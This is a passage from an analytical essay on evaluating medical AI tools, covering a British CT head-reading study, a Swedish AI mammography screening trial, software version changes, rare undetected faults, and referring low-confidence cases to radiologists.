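A British study of qER, a tool for reading head scans, had less favourable results (Novak, Shah and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial intelligence-assisted reader evaluation in acute CT head interpretation (AI-REACT)*). Fifteen emergency clinicians, 10 radiologists and 5 radiographers each read the same 150 CT scans twice, first unaided and then with qER at least two weeks later. Of these scans, 98 showed a critical abnormality such as bleeding or a fracture.

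Readers' average sensitivity rose from 82.8 to 89.7 per cent with the tool, while specificity fell from 84.5 to 78.9 per cent. Emergency clinicians became about as sensitive as unaided radiologists. But the readers' AUC for critical abnormalities did not improve significantly. Novak and colleagues conclude that the tool mainly made readers quicker to call a scan abnormal.

The value of such a shift depends on how common abnormal scans are. In the study, the average reader caught about 7 more of the 98 abnormal scans and wrongly flagged about 3 more of the 52 normal ones. If those rates held in a department where 100 of every 1,000 scans were abnormal, readers would catch about 7 more abnormal scans per 1,000 but wrongly flag about 50 more normal ones. An emergency department might accept the extra false alarms because a missed bleed can kill, but it would need enough radiologists to review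 those scans.

Testing the tool on its own also exposed weaknesses. In an earlier test on scans from India, it detected mass effect, in which a swelling or bleed pushes on the brain, with an AUC of 0.922. On the British scans, the AUC was 0.604, and the tool found only 29 per cent of cases. It also missed over 40 per cent of bleeds within the brain tissue, and its help did not make readers better at finding them. Testing revealed these faults without a heat map, but the results do not show why the tool did worse.

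Everyone read the scans unaided first, so the order of the readings could have affected the results. Qure.ai, which makes the tool, supported the study and employs some of the researchers. If anything, this makes the unflattering findings more credible.

### Whether marks count as explanations

Both studies tested software that marked suspected abnormalities on the images rather than giving only a score. In the Swedish trial, radiologists saw the risk score from the start. For examinations that scored 8 to 10, they could also display marks around suspicious areas, each with its own score from 1 to 98. They were instructed to read the images first and turn the marks on at the end. In the British study, qER listed the abnormalities it had detected, then showed the relevant slices of the scan with a coloured overlay on each abnormality.

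A supporter of explanation could therefore say that both studies tested explained AI, which is reasonable if an explanation is anything that helps a person check the advice. But the argument for transparency needs a stricter sense of explanation, and in that sense both tools remained black boxes. A mark indicates something about the patient, such as a possible tumour, without showing what the network relied on to produce it. Marks are probably useful because a radiologist can check the spot without trusting any account of how the network works.

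The trial's clearest evidence for unexplained AI comes from the examinations without marks. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an earlier report on the trial by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, states that the developers limited marks to about 30 per cent of examinations. For the others, the AI's score alone determined that one radiologist would read the images instead of two. The women in the AI group did at least as well as the other women in the trial on the outcomes measured, even though nobody could explain why a mammogram had received a particular score.

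The trial had no group with scores but no marks, so it cannot show how much the marks contributed. Hernström and colleagues think that showing radiologists both scores and marks may partly explain why detection rose by 29 per cent, compared with 4 to 5 per cent in two earlier studies that used AI differently. The earlier studies also used other software, so the comparison is weak. In one Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI result, and the software could send an examination to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this method also did better than conventional reading. AI can therefore help without influencing the first reading.

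### Replies from supporters of explanation

A trial provides evidence only about the conditions in which it took place. The Swedish trial used one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists, and it did not record race or ethnicity, so it cannot show whether the software works equally well for every ethnic group. Much of the reduction in workload came from replacing two readers with one. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, acknowledges in *What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography* that the reduction would be smaller where one reader is already standard, as in the United States.

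Software also changes faster than researchers can finish trials. The first women joined the trial, which used version 1.7 of Transpara, in April 2021, and the final results appeared almost five years later. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared that version with version 2.1 on past examinations from Norway. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of cancers found at screening, and the older one to 87.1 per cent. A clinic would presumably prefer the newer version, but the trial did not test it. Running a new version on stored images is a sensible substitute for a second trial, although it cannot show how radiologists will respond to different scores and marks.

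This weakens the comparison with medicines. Véliz and colleagues observe that aspirin works the same way from year to year, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. A patient who takes aspirin today gets the same compound that researchers tested, even if neither patient nor doctor knows how it works. Developers can similarly keep the software version constant, as in the trial. But they cannot keep the scanners, the patients or the way staff use the tool constant, so an opaque model needs closer monitoring than a pill. In ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), Lång, who led the trial, also calls for continuous monitoring.

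Rare failures are harder to deal with. If a fault affects a proportion p of patients, the chance that a trial of n patients includes none of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The AI group included 420 women with a known cancer. A fault that hid one cancer in 140 would have had about a 5 per cent chance of affecting none of them. Even if it had hidden three cancers, those would have looked like any other missed cancers. An explanation might reveal such a fault, as heat maps revealed the source tag in the horse pictures, but only if someone examined the right images.

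Some harms do not show up as errors. Véliz and colleagues describe an opaque model that recommends a course of chemotherapy. The recommendation may depend on how the developers weighed a longer life against pain, and a patient who would weigh them differently cannot tell whether it does. The model might still do well in a trial that measured survival. The patient needs to know what goal the developers set and what the other options are, but does not need to see the network's calculations.

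Policing has nothing comparable to the Swedish trial. In medicine, a biopsy or two years of follow-up usually shows whether the model was right. A police force often never learns who committed the crime, and a conviction is poor evidence that a match was right if the match helped to produce it. Forces could still test the software on photographs of known people and test their officers with planted searches that have no correct answer. These tests would measure false matches and careless checking, but not how many innocent people the police question or arrest in practice. Until someone measures that, a force cannot defend an opaque system with evidence like that for mammography. This lack of evidence is a reason to require corroboration and perhaps to delay use, but it does not show that explaining similarity scores would protect suspects.

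### Referring doubtful cases to people

A model can also report how sure it is and leave the doubtful cases to people. This does not require an explanation, but it gives a supervisor something that average accuracy cannot, which is a warning about a particular patient. It works best if the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right:

P(correct | confidence = c) = c

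For example, 80 per cent of the answers given with 80 per cent confidence should be correct. The hospital then chooses a confidence threshold and refers every case below it.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 scans, with 24 among the 800 it classifies with high confidence and 76 among the 200 it classifies with low confidence. If doctors read those 200 without its help and make 30 errors, the total falls to 54. But if the model's confidence is unrelated to its errors, the 200 scans referred to doctors will contain only about 20 of the model's errors. The doctors would still make 30, so the total would rise to about 110.

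A model's confidence has to be tested like any other output, but researchers rarely test it. Fahad and colleagues found that only one or two of the 24 studies they reviewed covered uncertainty, and that the studies seldom reported the thresholds at which people should act. A model can also assign high confidence to a wrong answer when an image is unlike any in its training data.

The Swedish trial offers the best measured result for a closely related method. Its software allocated radiologists by the risk of cancer, not by its own uncertainty, and sent 7.2 per cent of examinations to a second reader. This approach found more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings. The 368 examinations that received no score were to have the standard two readers, a simple safeguard against software failure. Radiologists also often corrected the model, recalling only 38.9 per cent of the women it had placed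 in the top 1 per cent, although they had been told to recall all but the obvious false alarms.

The weak point is the examinations that the software does not refer. In the Norwegian comparison, the version used in the trial gave its top score to only 45 per cent of interval cancers, and the newer version did no better. Under the Swedish rule, only one reader would have examined the other 55 per cent, although some of those cancers may not have been visible on the mammogram.

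A screening programme could check for this by sending a random sample of low-scoring examinations to a second radiologist. About 49,000 examinations in the trial had scores of 1 to 9, so a 2 per cent sample would have contained nearly 1,000. If single readers missed one visible cancer in every 1,000 examinations, the sample would have contained about one missed cancer. To tell whether the software had started to miss more, several programmes would have to pool their results, or one would have to collect them for years.
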